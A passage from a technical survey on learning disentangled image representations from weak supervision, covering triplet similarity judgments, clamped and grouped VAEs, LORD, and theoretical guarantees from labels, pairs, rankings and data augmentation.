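They also showed that 50(md log 5 + log 1000) choices for m objects and d dimensions are enough to keep the error on new triplets within ten percentage points of the training error, with 99.9% probability. For 1,854 objects and 44 dimensions this comes to 6.6 million choices, more than four times as many as VICE had, so the bound is a cautious guide for planning an experiment.

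These answers are so noisy that even a perfect predictor of the majority view would be wrong about a third of the time on individual choices. Chen and Batmanghelich's method lost much of its advantage with far less simulated noise than that. The comparison is imperfect, because people disagree most about triplets with no clear answer, whereas simulated errors are equally likely on easy and hard ones. Still, results from error-free triplets probably overstate what the same number of human answers would achieve.

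### Choices by language and multimodal models

The THINGS collection has since grown. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used 4.7 million valid choices from 12,340 people recruited online. Quality checks had removed 15% of the 5.5 million choices collected, mostly because people answered too fast or in repetitive patterns. At the stated pay of 10 cents per 20 choices, the whole collection cost about $27,600 in wages. The 300,000 triplets of the Yale experiment would cost $1,500 at that rate.

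Du and colleagues gave the same triplets to ChatGPT-3.5 as object descriptions and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as pictures, then used SPoSE to fit 66 dimensions to each model's answers.

| | People | Gemini Pro Vision | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the source's own new choices (%) | 64.1 | 63.4 | 56.7 |
| Estimated ceiling (%) | 67.2 | 73.8 | 65.1 |
| Dimensions that are easy to interpret, of 66 | 62 | 57 | 60 |
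| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | – | 42 | 31 |

The models' dimensions are about as easy to name as the human ones, but they differ. People's choices produced separate dimensions for red, white and black, and for tubular and spherical shapes. The models' choices produced no such colour dimensions and split categories more finely, for example into vegetables, frozen treats and headwear. Replacing people with these models, which are now several generations old, would therefore have produced dimensions that are easy to name but miss some of the factors that matter to human viewers.

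An odd-one-out choice does not identify the property that decided it. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) infers this property afterwards by removing each of the 66 human dimensions in turn from the three objects' vectors and recalculating the probability of the human choice. It takes the dimension whose removal changes the probability most as the reason for the choice. The result is close to a triplet judgment in which the property to compare was specified.

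In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) generated 24,342 image triplets and asked people which image differed most in a named aspect, such as lighting, pose or background. They collected about a million votes. The aspects are free text instead of a fixed list, with about ten per triplet and five votes on each. They dropped a question if three or more people chose "can't tell".

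Two randomly chosen voters agreed 67.5% of the time. A model can score higher than this, because when four of five voters choose the same image, two random votes agree 68% of the time, but a model that picks the favourite matches 80% of voters. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing model tested, agreed with a random voter 58.4% of the time. DreamSim, which gives one overall similarity regardless of the question, agreed 50.5% of the time. After training on the votes, Wang and colleagues' model came within 2.8 points of the 67.5%.

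In that model, the text of the question serves the same purpose as the learned mask for the Yale faces, and the model can handle questions that nobody listed in advance. The separation is still incomplete. Given a picture of two ducks and asked to compare only the number of objects, the model scored other pairs of ducks as more similar than pairs of other things.

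## Batches and groups in which a known factor is held fixed

Similarity judgments take someone's time for every comparison. Often the way images were collected already shows which ones share a factor, without anyone having to label its value. A rendering program can rotate a face and keep everything else fixed, the frames of a video clip show the same person, and a web search for a name returns many photographs of one celebrity.

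### Letting one latent variable change at a time

In *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015) trained a VAE on faces rendered from a three-dimensional model. The network compresses an image of 150 × 150 pixels into 200 latent variables. They reserved one variable for the azimuth of the head (left to right), one for its elevation (up and down) and one for the azimuth of the lamp. The other 197 hold the intrinsic properties of the face, such as its shape, texture and expression.

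The images in a training batch differ in only one of these four respects. An azimuth batch shows one face under one lamp, turned to different angles, while an intrinsic batch shows different faces in the same pose and light. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Choose azimuth, elevation, lamp or intrinsic properties at random, and draw a batch in which only that changes.
2. Encode every image in the batch.
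3. Leave the variable for the changing property free. Replace the values of all the other variables with their averages over the batch, which Kulkarni and colleagues call clamping.
4. Decode the resulting codes, measure the reconstruction error and train the decoder on it in the usual way.
5. Pass the gradient of the error back to the encoder unchanged for the free variable.
6. For each clamped variable, discard that gradient and send the encoder 1/100 of the difference between the variable's value and its batch average.

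Suppose, for illustration, that the code has only three variables and that an azimuth batch contains three images of one face.

| | Azimuth | Lamp | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's output, image A | −1.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Encoder's output, image B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Encoder's output, image C | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Decoder's input, image A | −1.0 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Decoder's input, image B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
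| Decoder's input, image C | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Gradient to the encoder, image A | from reconstruction | 0 | −0.001 |
| Gradient to the encoder, image B | from reconstruction | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Gradient to the encoder, image C | from reconstruction | 0.003 | 0.005 |

The encoder gave the same face three different identity values, so the identity variable had probably encoded part of the head's turn. Averaging the values removes that information before it reaches the decoder, so the reconstructions can improve only if the azimuth variable accounts for the differences between the images. Training moves each output against its gradient, so the identity value for image C falls a little and the one for image B rises, and it does not matter what common value they approach. Kulkarni and colleagues keep this gradient small because it could otherwise overwhelm the reconstruction, and they found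 by trial that scaling it by 1/100 works well.

The supervision consists of knowing which property changes in each batch and assigning a variable to it in advance, without giving the model any angles in degrees. The intrinsic block needs more training because it is much larger than the others, and after extensive testing Kulkarni and colleagues settled on a ratio of about 1:1:1:10 for azimuth, elevation, lamp and intrinsic batches.

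### Rendered faces and chairs

The face network trained on about 12,000 batches of 20 images. Kulkarni and colleagues plotted each reserved variable against the true angle on new images and found that the encoder predicted all three angles reasonably well. The azimuth variable has a break at 0°, where the face looks straight ahead, as if the network treated left and right profiles separately. Someone who moves this variable smoothly past the frontal view may therefore see a jump. The break would not lower the MIG as long as each value still corresponds to one angle, because the MIG measures information and not smoothness.

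They also trained an identical network without clamping, as an entangled baseline. To turn a head with the baseline, they changed only the latent variable that varied most across an azimuth batch. In the example pictures, the clamped network re-rendered the face from new angles much better than the baseline, but there is no score for this comparison. The test also puts the baseline at a disadvantage, because if an ordinary VAE spreads azimuth over many variables, changing one of them cannot turn the head properly, even if changing several would. The pictures are therefore good evidence that clamping gathers azimuth into a single variable, but weaker evidence that it improves rendering.

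A second experiment used 1,357 chair models, each rendered from 60 viewpoints, with about 1,200 chairs for training and 150 for testing. One of the 200 latent variables represented the chair's rotation, and the other 199 represented everything else. The network rotated some unseen chairs smoothly but made others jump between a few fixed angles. It also had to fill in parts hidden in the input image, and it gave one chair arms when the image did not show whether it had any.

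Batches like these are easy to render but very hard to photograph, because two photographs of one person usually differ in pose, light, expression and background at once.

### One content code for each group

A weaker requirement is that the images in a group share one factor while everything else varies freely. Bouchacourt, Tomioka and Nowozin (2017) built the ML-VAE for such data in *Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder*, and Hosoya (2018) built the Group VAE in *Group-based Learning of Disentangled Representations with Generalizability for Novel Contents*. Both models split the code into content, which all members of a group share, and style (Hosoya calls it "transformation"), which is specific to each image. If each group contains images of one person, content should capture identity, and style should capture pose, lighting and background.

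To generate a group G, the model draws one content code c, draws a style code s for each image, and decodes each pair. Training maximises the ELBO of the whole group:

$$\sum_{i\in G}\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x_i|c,s_i)\big]-\sum_{i\in G}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s_i|x_i)\,\|\,p(s)\big)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(c|x_G)\,\|\,p(c)\big)$$

The sum over styles adds a penalty for every image, but the content term adds only one per group. This encourages the model to put shared information into the content code. In a group of ten images of the same handwritten digit, storing the digit in the content code adds about 2.3 nats, while storing it in all ten style codes adds about 23. In a group of two, the penalties are 2.3 and 4.6 nats, so the incentive is much weaker.

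The encoder gives every image its own normal distribution over the content, with mean μ and variance σ², and the model has to merge these into one distribution for the group. The ML-VAE multiplies the densities, which yields another normal distribution:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_G^2}=\sum_{i\in G}\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2},\qquad \mu_G=\sigma_G^2\sum_{i\in G}\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The Group VAE averages the means and averages the variances:

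$$\mu_G=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\mu_i,\qquad \sigma_G^2=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}\sigma_i^2$$

For a blurred photograph of a person, an encoder might give a content variable a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and for a sharp one, a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25. In the product, the inverse variances, 1 and 4, add up to 5, so the group's variance is 1/5 = 0.2 and its mean is (1 × 0 + 4 × 2)/5 = 1.6. Averaging gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.625. The product's mean is closer to the sharp photograph's and its variance is lower than either image's, whereas the average weights the two images equally. With ten photographs of variance 0.25, the product has a variance of 0.025 and the average still has 0.25. When there is only one image, as often happens after training, both formulas return the encoder's output.

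Neither formula gives a larger variance when the means are farther apart, so means of 0 and 20 would give the same variances as 0 and 2. A mixture, which averages the two densities, does get wider, and in the example its variance is 0.625 + 1 = 1.625. Bouchacourt and colleagues tried a mixture, but its KL term has no exact formula and needs sampling. With the mixture, exchanging the style codes of two images in their face experiments also changed the facial features, so the style codes apparently contained information about identity.

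### Celebrities, turned heads and walking people

The tests of the two methods cover five collections of grouped images in total. Every test set except MNIST's contains only people, chairs or clips that were not used in training.

| Method | Images | Shared within a group | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-VAE | MNIST | Digit | 50,000 images | 10,000 images |
| ML-VAE | MS-Celeb-1M photographs | Person | 48,880 people | 25,000 people |
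| Group VAE | Multi-PIE faces | Person and outfit | 268 people | 69 people |
| Group VAE | Chairs | Chair type | 650 types | 159 types |
| Group VAE | KTH videos | Clip | 960 clips of 20 people | 240 clips of 5 people |

These groupings provide different amounts of supervision. Sorting all the MNIST images by digit takes as many judgments as labelling them and leaves out only the digits' names. The celebrity photographs came from search engines, up to ten per query, and Bouchacourt and colleagues did not remove the wrong results. For KTH, Hosoya needed to know only which clip each frame came from. Both models can also encode a person absent from their training data, because they represent content as a continuous code instead of a list of classes. The semi-supervised model for handwritten digits cannot do this with a new class.

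To test the separation, Bouchacourt and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise the digit or the person from each part of the code. The content code was about as informative as the whole code of an ordinary VAE, while the style code contained little information about either. Accuracy from the content code rose as they combined more images of the same group. In one example, the model misclassified a digit from a single image but classified it correctly after combining four.

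Hosoya compared the two methods using groups of five images. Both methods combined the content of one image with the style of another to produce reasonable pictures of the right person in the right pose, and the quality was about the same for people in and outside the training set. An ordinary VAE trained without groups failed at this task.

A sharper test used the content codes for recognition. For each unseen person, chair or clip, Hosoya kept the codes of one to ten example images and assigned every remaining image to the class of the most similar example. The Group VAE did better on average for faces and chairs, and the ML-VAE did moderately better for KTH. But three runs of the same method could differ widely, and the best ML-VAE runs matched the Group VAE. The best ML-VAE run on faces learned a variance of 1 for every image, which turns the weighted mean into a plain average. These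 results suggest that the ML-VAE's weighted mean has little advantage over a plain average.

Hosoya's analysis of the codes suggests a reason. In the ML-VAE, a content variable tended to be precise for one viewpoint and imprecise for the others, so different variables described the face from the left, the front and the right. This is a sensible way to pool evidence, since a profile shows one ear clearly and a frontal view shows neither well, but it makes the content code depend on pose, which the grouping was supposed to prevent. The Group VAE used fewer content variables, and they were about equally precise from all viewpoints.

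### Shared content in the style code

The group ELBO penalizes shared information less when it is stored in the content code, but the model can still store it in the style codes. The decoder can then ignore the content code, just as it could ignore the digit label in the semi-supervised models. Hosoya found that the method worked only when the style code was very small, with three variables to the content code's 100. Mathieu and colleagues had reported that their swapping method needed an adversarial discriminator, and Hosoya attributes the group method's success without one to the small style code.

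In *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation*, Szabó and colleagues call the leak the shortcut problem and show that it grows with the size of the style code. They rendered about 3,300 cars from 24 viewpoints and trained an autoencoder to reconstruct each image from its own style and the content of another view of the same car. With two style variables, the model transferred viewpoints between cars correctly. With 128, the transfers got worse because the style code encoded the car as well as the viewpoint. Adding a discriminator that judged pairs of images fixed this at every size they tried, but it required adversarial training, which is often unstable.

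Gabbay and Hoshen (2019), in *Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement*, measured the leak in the ML-VAE by training classifiers to predict each factor from the part of the code meant to exclude it. From the style code, a classifier identified the car model on Cars3D with 77% accuracy and the class on SmallNORB with 90%, where guessing gives under 1%. On CelebA it identified the person 17% of the time. From the content code, a classifier identified the viewpoint with 96% accuracy on Cars3D and 93% on SmallNORB. These figures contradict the clean separation that Bouchacourt and colleagues reported. They are hard to dismiss, even though the data and networks differ and Gabbay and Hoshen were proposing a rival method.

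That rival, called LORD, drops the encoder during the main stage of training. Each car has one content code, and each image one style code, and training adjusts these numbers directly along with the decoder. All images of a car use exactly the same content code, so it cannot record the view of any one of them. The style codes work like the residual codes in the later method of Gabbay and colleagues, with noise of fixed size and a penalty on large values during training, and encoders fitted afterwards. Gabbay and Hoshen changed one component at a time on Cars3D:

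| Content code | Style code | Car model predicted from style (%) | View predicted from content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's outputs, averaged over the batch | Encoder with KL penalty | 95 | 96 |
| Learned directly for each car | Encoder with KL penalty | 93 | 1 |
| Learned directly for each car | Encoder with fixed noise | 22 | 1 |
| Learned directly for each car | Learned directly for each image, with fixed noise | under 1 | 1 |
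| Guessing | Guessing | under 1 | 1 |

The view could still be predicted from the content code when that code was averaged over a batch, but using one exact code per car removed this information. The KL penalty did almost nothing to keep information about the car out of the style code. On SmallNORB, Gabbay and Hoshen found that 126 of the 128 style variables had collapsed to the prior. The other two had large means and tiny variances, so they could still carry a lot of information.

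The model with an encoder and fixed noise (22% in the table) reached a slightly lower training loss than the full method, 13.34 against 13.94, so the objective does not favour the cleaner code on these images. The full method learns the cleaner code because its codes start out random, as the residual codes did, and so contain nothing about the car. Bouchacourt and colleagues had also tried learning the codes without an encoder. This separated content from style, but the images were poor and each new picture took a long optimisation to encode. Gabbay and Hoshen avoided the long optimisation by adding encoders, and found that a perceptual loss, which compares images through the features of a pretrained network, greatly improved the images.

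Another remedy keeps the encoder but changes the penalty. Tran, Khasahmadi and colleagues (2021), in *Group-disentangled Representation Learning with Weakly-Supervised Regularization*, add the KL divergence between a pair's content codes to the loss, so that training pulls the codes together instead of merging them. Bouchacourt and colleagues had tried nearly the same penalty on celebrity photographs and found that the model set every content code to the prior, which makes the divergence zero and leaves all the information in the style code. Tran and colleagues avoid this collapse by alternating between pairs that share content and pairs that share style.

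Tran and colleagues score the result with a group version of the MIG, which compares how much information about a set of factors is in the block meant for them with how much is in the other block. On Shapes3D, content covers the object's colour, size and shape, and style covers the floor colour, wall colour and viewing angle. The table gives medians over five seeds and a range of settings. Their method is called GroupVAE, like Hosoya's, but the two are different methods.

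| Group MIG | Cars3D | Shapes3D | dSprites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-VAE | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Hosoya's Group VAE | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Tran and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

On Shapes3D, the ordinary MIG is nearly the same for all three methods, at 0.31 or 0.32, because it does not measure which block a factor ended up in. The published formula for the group score takes the absolute value of the difference, so a code with content and style swapped would also score well. Part of the improvement may also come from extra supervision, since the two older methods merge codes only for pairs with the same content. On dSprites, Tran and colleagues found that the older methods' scores and their spread depended on group size, as the 2.3-nat calculation would suggest.

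### Style codes with a different zero for each group

Preventing leaks does not make style codes comparable between groups. This problem is called the reference ambiguity, and an earlier example was a pose code that runs in opposite directions for two people. Szabó and colleagues prove that it arises when the learner knows which attribute changed between two images but not by how much. Let c be the car, v the viewpoint, and f(v, c) the image, with v and c independent. The learner sees pairs of images of the same car from two unknown viewpoints.

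The pairs determine the car but not the viewpoint. If the two content codes must be equal, the content code cannot depend on the viewpoint, and different cars need different codes or the decoder could not reconstruct them. But the encoder can output T(v, c) as the style code, where T is a function that rearranges the viewpoints differently for different cars but leaves their overall distribution unchanged. The decoder also receives c, so it can undo the rearrangement and reconstruct every image perfectly, and pairs made by swapping styles have the same distribution as real pairs. Such a function exists whenever at least two viewpoints are equally probable.

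With viewpoints spread evenly around a circle, T could measure each car's angle from a different reference direction, such as the front of one car and the left side of another. A view of 30° would then have the code 30 for the first car and 120 for the second. Giving the first car the second car's style code would turn it to 120° instead of 30°.

Kulkarni and colleagues rule this out by including intrinsic batches, which contain different faces in exactly the same pose, in training. Clamping makes the decoder reconstruct all the faces in a batch from one azimuth value, so the value has to mean the same angle for every face. Building these batches requires knowing that two different people are in the same pose. The grouped models are trained without this information, and collecting it for photographs would mean aligning poses across people by hand. Later work turned the general point, that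 sharing a factor constrains one part of the code more than the rest, into a formal guarantee.

Networks often avoid the ambiguity. Szabó and colleagues saw no sign of it on MNIST or on their rendered cars against a white background. When they put random photographs behind the cars, some transfers showed the wrong viewpoint, though most were still right. They suggest that the greater complexity of the images caused the errors. Networks probably succeed in most cases because they process similar cars in similar ways, which makes one shared reference direction easier to learn than a separate one for each car. The pairs do not guarantee a shared direction, however, and it seems least dependable on cluttered photographs, where it would matter most.

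### Grouped data after 2021

Several newer methods use class labels as the grouping, usually to make a classifier ignore irrelevant properties of its input. *Weakly Supervised Invariant Representation Learning Via Disentangling Known and Unknown Nuisance Factors* (Zhu, Xie and Abd-Almageed, 2022) averages the means and variances of all images of a class in the batch, as Hosoya does, and requires the decoder to produce the same image from the averaged code as from the original. On coloured handwritten digits, the model's worst-case accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 66.2% for a plain classifier and 80.3% for the best earlier method. On Shapes3D, the plain classifier had slightly higher average accuracy (98.9% against 98.5%). The model also uses a contrastive loss and pairs of images that differ in a known number of factors, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the averaging.

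*D-LORD for Motion Stylization* (2024) separates class from content in recordings of human movement and checks whether either code contains information about the other factor, as Gabbay and Hoshen did. It reports that the class codes don't cluster by content label and the content codes don't cluster by class label. The evaluation also includes linear classifiers, whose failure to predict these labels would be stronger evidence of separation than a plot without clusters.

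*CGRL* (2026) applies the idea to graphs, where the items to classify are nodes in a network. It splits each node's code into a part for the causes of its class and a part for influences from its surroundings. A penalty reduces the variance of the causal part among nodes of the same class. The gradient of a variance is proportional to each value's difference from the group average, so the penalty pulls the causal parts together, much as the 1/100 gradient did with codes for rendered faces in 2015.

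All these methods require a group label for every training example. Gabbay and colleagues found that LORD performs poorly when the labels are partial, and other researchers have since worked with pairs of images with no record of what they share.

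## What each form of supervision guarantees

Even with grouped photographs, the style code could store information about the content, and its zero point could differ from group to group. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked which failures a given kind of supervision rules out for every model that fits the data, without relying on a network's inductive biases. They split disentanglement into two properties and proved that labels, pairs and rankings of one factor all guarantee the same property.

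### Consistency and restrictiveness

Suppose a generator g makes pictures of objects that vary in size, shape and colour from latent variables Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃, where Z₁ is meant to control size.

- Z₁ is consistent with size if fixing Z₁ fixes the size, whatever values Z₂ and Z₃ take.
- Z₁ is restricted to size if changing Z₁ alone changes only the size and leaves shape and colour as they were.

Z₁ disentangles size if it has both properties. To write consistency as an equation, let e* be an ideal instrument that reads the true size from any image. Draw a value z₁ once and the other two variables twice, as z₂₃ and z₂₃′. Consistency requires

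$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| e^*_{\text{size}}(g(z_1,z_{23})) - e^*_{\text{size}}(g(z_1,z'_{23}))\big\|^2 = 0$$

Restrictiveness means that the readings of shape and colour agree when z₂₃ is fixed and z₁ is drawn twice. The repeated draws are conditional on the fixed variables, so the definitions still work if large objects are usually red. In that case, even a perfect code would get a lower MIG, because its colour variable would carry information about size.

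A trained model can have one property without the other. In a public library of unsupervised models, Shu and colleagues found one trained on Shapes3D in which a latent variable determines the object's colour but also affects its shape. In another, a latent variable affects only the object's colour, but that colour also depends on the other latent variables.

### One guarantee from labels, pairs or rankings

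Shu and colleagues analysed three kinds of supervision. For size, they work as follows:

- Restricted labelling gives the size of the object in each image, but not its shape or colour.
- Match pairing gives two images and names the factors they share. In share pairing, the two images share only the size. In change pairing, they differ only in size.
- Rank pairing gives two random images and states which object is larger.

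The generator must reproduce the supervision as well as the images. For share pairing, it draws Z₁ once and the other variables twice, then decodes the two resulting codes into a pair of images. Training succeeds when the generated pairs have the same distribution as the real ones, which Shu and colleagues call distribution matching.

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* proves that if the generated data match the distribution of the real data exactly, labelling, share pairing or ranking on size makes Z₁ consistent with size. In the proof for share pairing, the instrument e* always reads the same size from both images of a real pair. Generated pairs have the same distribution, so e* also reads the same size from both images of a generated pair, which have the same Z₁.

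Labels work similarly. The reading equals the label in every real example, so it must equal Z₁ in every generated one. For rankings, suppose two objects had the same Z₁ but different sizes. Raising Z₁ slightly for the smaller and lowering it slightly for the larger would produce a pair whose order by Z₁ contradicts its order by size. The generator would produce such pairs with positive probability, but the real data contain none.

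With unlimited data, a yes-or-no comparison gives the same guarantee as an exact measurement. But rankings need a factor with an order, so they work for size but not for shape.

### Why size supervision cannot separate colour

None of the three guarantees that Z₁ is restricted to size. Suppose size and colour are independent factors, each with two equally likely values. In the true model, Z₁ sets the size and Z₂ sets the colour. In an alternative model, Z₁ still sets the size, but the colour is Z₁ XOR Z₂, which is 1 (red) when the two differ and 0 (blue) when they are equal.

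| Z₁ | Z₂ | True model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | small, blue | small, blue |
| 0 | 1 | small, red | small, red |
| 1 | 0 | large, blue | large, red |
| 1 | 1 | large, red | large, blue |

Both models produce each of the four pictures a quarter of the time, and the size label equals Z₁ in both. In a pair that shares its size, the two colours are independent coin flips under either model, and rankings by size depend only on Z₁, so no amount of size supervision can distinguish the models. But in the alternative model, flipping Z₁ always flips the colour too, so Z₁ is consistent with size but not restricted to it. Z₂ does not represent colour, because its meaning reverses between small and large objects.

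This reversal is the reference ambiguity of the grouped models. *Challenges in Disentangling Independent Factors of Variation* proved that the ambiguity exists for pairs that share a factor. Shu and colleagues extended the result to labels and rankings, so it also applies to the digit labels of the semi-supervised VAE.

### Rules for combining guarantees

Let C(I) mean that the latent variables in a set I are consistent with the factors in I, and let R(I) mean that they are restricted to them. Shu and colleagues prove three rules:

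- Complement: C(I) holds exactly when R holds for all the variables outside I. If fixing Z₁ fixes the size, then changing Z₂ and Z₃ cannot alter it.
- Union: C(I) and C(J) imply C(I ∪ J), and the same is true of R.
- Intersection: C(I) and C(J) imply C(I ∩ J), and the same is true of R.

These rules show how to separate size, shape and colour completely:

1. Collect share pairs for each factor. By the theorem, each latent variable is consistent with its own factor.
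2. By the union rule, Z₂ and Z₃ together are consistent with shape and colour.
3. By the complement rule, Z₁ is restricted to size.
4. Z₁ is both consistent with size and restricted to it, so it disentangles size. The same steps work for shape and colour.

In the XOR example, adding pairs that share a colour rules out the alternative model. The two images in a real pair always have the same colour. The alternative model gives both images the same Z₂, but their colours match only when Z₁ also matches, which happens half the time.

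The intersection rule can reduce the number of kinds of pairs. For the six factors of Shapes3D, four kinds are enough if each shares three factors:

| Kind of pair | Shared factors |
|---|---|
| A | Floor colour, wall colour, object colour |
| B | Floor colour, size, shape |
| C | Wall colour, size, viewing angle |
| D | Object colour, shape, viewing angle |

Any two kinds have exactly one shared factor in common, and each of the six factors is common to one such combination. The rule therefore gives consistency for every factor, and full disentanglement follows as before.

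The intersection rule for consistency and the union rule for restrictiveness also require a condition that Shu and colleagues call zig-zag connectedness. This means it must be possible to move between any two combinations of factor values by changing one set of factors at a time, without leaving the range of the data. Suppose a dataset contains only small, dark objects and large, pale ones. Changing size alone or brightness alone never leads from one cluster to the other, so a model could keep shape fixed under either change and still turn cubes into spheres when both change together.

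### Experiments with GANs

Shu and colleagues tested the theory on Shapes3D, dSprites, a version of dSprites with patches of *The Scream*, SmallNORB and Cars3D. They trained GANs whose discriminators received either images with their labels or pairs of images. They then trained an encoder to invert each generator, using the images it generated. For most supervision settings, they trained 32 models with different network and training choices.

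The consistency score is based on how much the encoder's value for a factor differs between real images that share that factor. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared difference for these images to the mean squared difference for random pairs. A score of 1 means perfect consistency, and restrictiveness has a corresponding score.

Heatmaps of the Shapes3D scores have the supervised factor on one axis and the measured factor on the other. The theory predicts that the highest scores lie on the diagonal, where the two factors are the same. The highest scores did lie there for labels, share pairs and rankings (measured by consistency) and for change pairs (measured by restrictiveness).

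In a fifth heatmap, Shu and colleagues tested the intersection rule with two sets of pairs in which different but overlapping groups of factors changed. Five of the six combinations behaved as predicted. The researchers traced the exception to GANs with an extra discriminator layer, which had failed to match the distribution of pairs.

Shu and colleagues also compared consistency and restrictiveness across all 864 Shapes3D models from these tests. Each model had supervision aimed at only one of these properties for a single factor, and neither property implies the other. Even so, models with high consistency for a factor usually also had high restrictiveness for it. The supervision cannot explain this correlation, so they attribute it to the networks' inductive biases. They suspect the correlation led earlier researchers to believe that labels or share pairs for one factor are enough to disentangle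 it.

Why networks have this bias remained an open question. One possible reason is that the alternative models are harder to learn, because the XOR generator needs a separate colour rule for each size while the true generator needs only one.

Orthogonality may also play a part. In Shu and colleagues' counterexample, the first factor is an angle, the other two give a point in a disc, and the alternative generator rotates the disc by the angle Z₁. The columns of its Jacobian for Z₁ and Z₂ have an inner product of −Z₃, which is zero only on one line through the disc. Simon and colleagues require these columns to be orthogonal, which would exclude this generator. However, there is no direct evidence that GANs prefer orthogonal columns, and the argument does not cover discrete factors such as those in the XOR example.

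### Weak supervision against full labels

In the last set of experiments, Shu and colleagues supervised every factor at once, using only share pairs, only change pairs or only rankings. They compared these models with an unsupervised GAN and a GAN trained on labels for all the factors. The weakly supervised models had consistently high MIGs and did better than the unsupervised GAN on almost all six disentanglement scores. In some cases they also did better than the GAN trained on all the labels.

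A full set of labels determines which images share a factor and which object is larger, so the weaker signals cannot have contained more information, and their advantage must come from the training. Training could also fail, since some settings made it hard for a GAN to match all six sets of Shapes3D pairs at once. The supervision came from the datasets' known factor values, so the results do not show how many human judgments the method would need.

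Pairs can also help in choosing among trained models, which previously required labels. Calculating the consistency score requires only pairs that share a factor, and Shu and colleagues found that consistency and restrictiveness were a workable substitute for the usual scores when choosing settings. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) similarly calculates modularity scores from similarity information alone.

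### What the guarantees assume

The theorem requires the learner to know which factors a pair shares. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) points out this limitation, and a later theorem for pairs that differ in a few factors does not need these annotations. Some factors, such as the individual toy in SmallNORB, may have no supervision. If every other factor has enough supervision to be consistent, those factors are still separate from one another, but changing a variable that represents one of them may also change the unsupervised factor.

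The theory also assumes that an image determines all its factors and that the learned generator is invertible. Ordinary GANs don't meet the second condition, although Shu and colleagues saw no practical harm from this.

Other training methods can fail where exact matching would not. In *Right for the Right Latent Factors*, Shao, Stelzner and Kersting (2022) consider a VAE that only penalises differences between the Z₁ values of two paired images. Setting Z₁ to a constant removes the penalty, and Bouchacourt and colleagues saw this same collapse with celebrity photographs. To prevent it, Shao and colleagues add a few labels and train two classifiers, one that must predict the factor from Z₁ and one that must fail to predict it from the rest of the code.

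Shao and colleagues state that this makes Z₁ restricted to the factor, but they prove only that the rest of the code is statistically independent of that factor. The XOR model shows that independence is not enough, because Z₂ is independent of size but still flips when size changes and colour stays fixed. Their experiments also used images in which only the target factor changed, and such pairs can supply the missing guarantee.

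No finite training run matches a distribution exactly. Suppose sizes range from 0 to 1, the two images in each real pair have the same size, and the probability of any event differs by at most δ between real and generated pairs. Then the mean squared difference in size within generated pairs is also at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the root-mean-square difference is at most about 0.22. But a classifier can often tell a GAN's images from real ones, which pushes δ towards 1 and makes the bound useless.

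*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies the same question for a family of models that includes image classifiers and language models. If two such models have exactly the same output distribution and their codes are sufficiently varied, one model's codes are a linear transformation of the other's. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this can fail when the distributions differ by an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, had similar accuracy but dissimilar codes. Their theorem does not apply to GANs, but it shows that a guarantee for identical distributions need not hold approximately for similar ones.

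### Augmented images and blocks of content

Self-supervised learning gets its pairs for free by altering each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. This process, called data augmentation, is meant to vary the style and leave the content unchanged. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, asked what such pairs identify. Their main theorem concerns an encoder g that minimises

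$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-g(\tilde x)\|^2 - H(g(x))$$

where x and x̃ are the two versions of an image and H is the entropy of the code. The first term is smallest when both versions have the same code, which removes anything that varies between them. A constant code would also satisfy it, so the entropy term rewards codes that spread out over the available range. The encoder does best by keeping all the content and none of the style. Contrastive learning, which pulls the codes of two versions together and pushes the codes of different images apart, approximates this objective.

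The theorem guarantees block identification, meaning that the code equals h(c), where c is the true content and h is some invertible function. The code therefore contains all the information about the content and nothing else, but its coordinates need not match individual factors. Suppose the content consists of size and elongation. An encoder that outputs their sum and difference still gives both versions of an image the same code, so training on the pairs does not favor an encoder that outputs size and elongation separately. The theorem also guarantees nothing about the style, because augmented pairs are match pairs that share the content block, and they guarantee consistency only for that block.

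This result allows factors to depend on one another, including style that depends on content, whereas the impossibility theorem for unlabelled data assumes that factors are independent. This result does assume that the image-forming process is smooth and invertible, that every style variable sometimes changes, and that the encoder has as many outputs as there are content variables.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with five content and five style variables. They used R², where 1 is perfect prediction, to measure how well the learned code predicted content and style separately.

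| Chance that each style variable changes | Dependence among variables | Content R² | Style R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | None | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | Within each block | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 75% | Within each block, and style depends on content | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Style that depends on content is partly predictable even from a perfect content code, so the 0.80 in the bottom row is not by itself evidence of a leak.

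For a more realistic test, they rendered images of seven classes of object, including teapots and hares, under a coloured spotlight. They then trained an encoder with eight outputs on augmented pairs. The table shows how well the encoder's code predicted four of the factors, where 1 is again perfect prediction.

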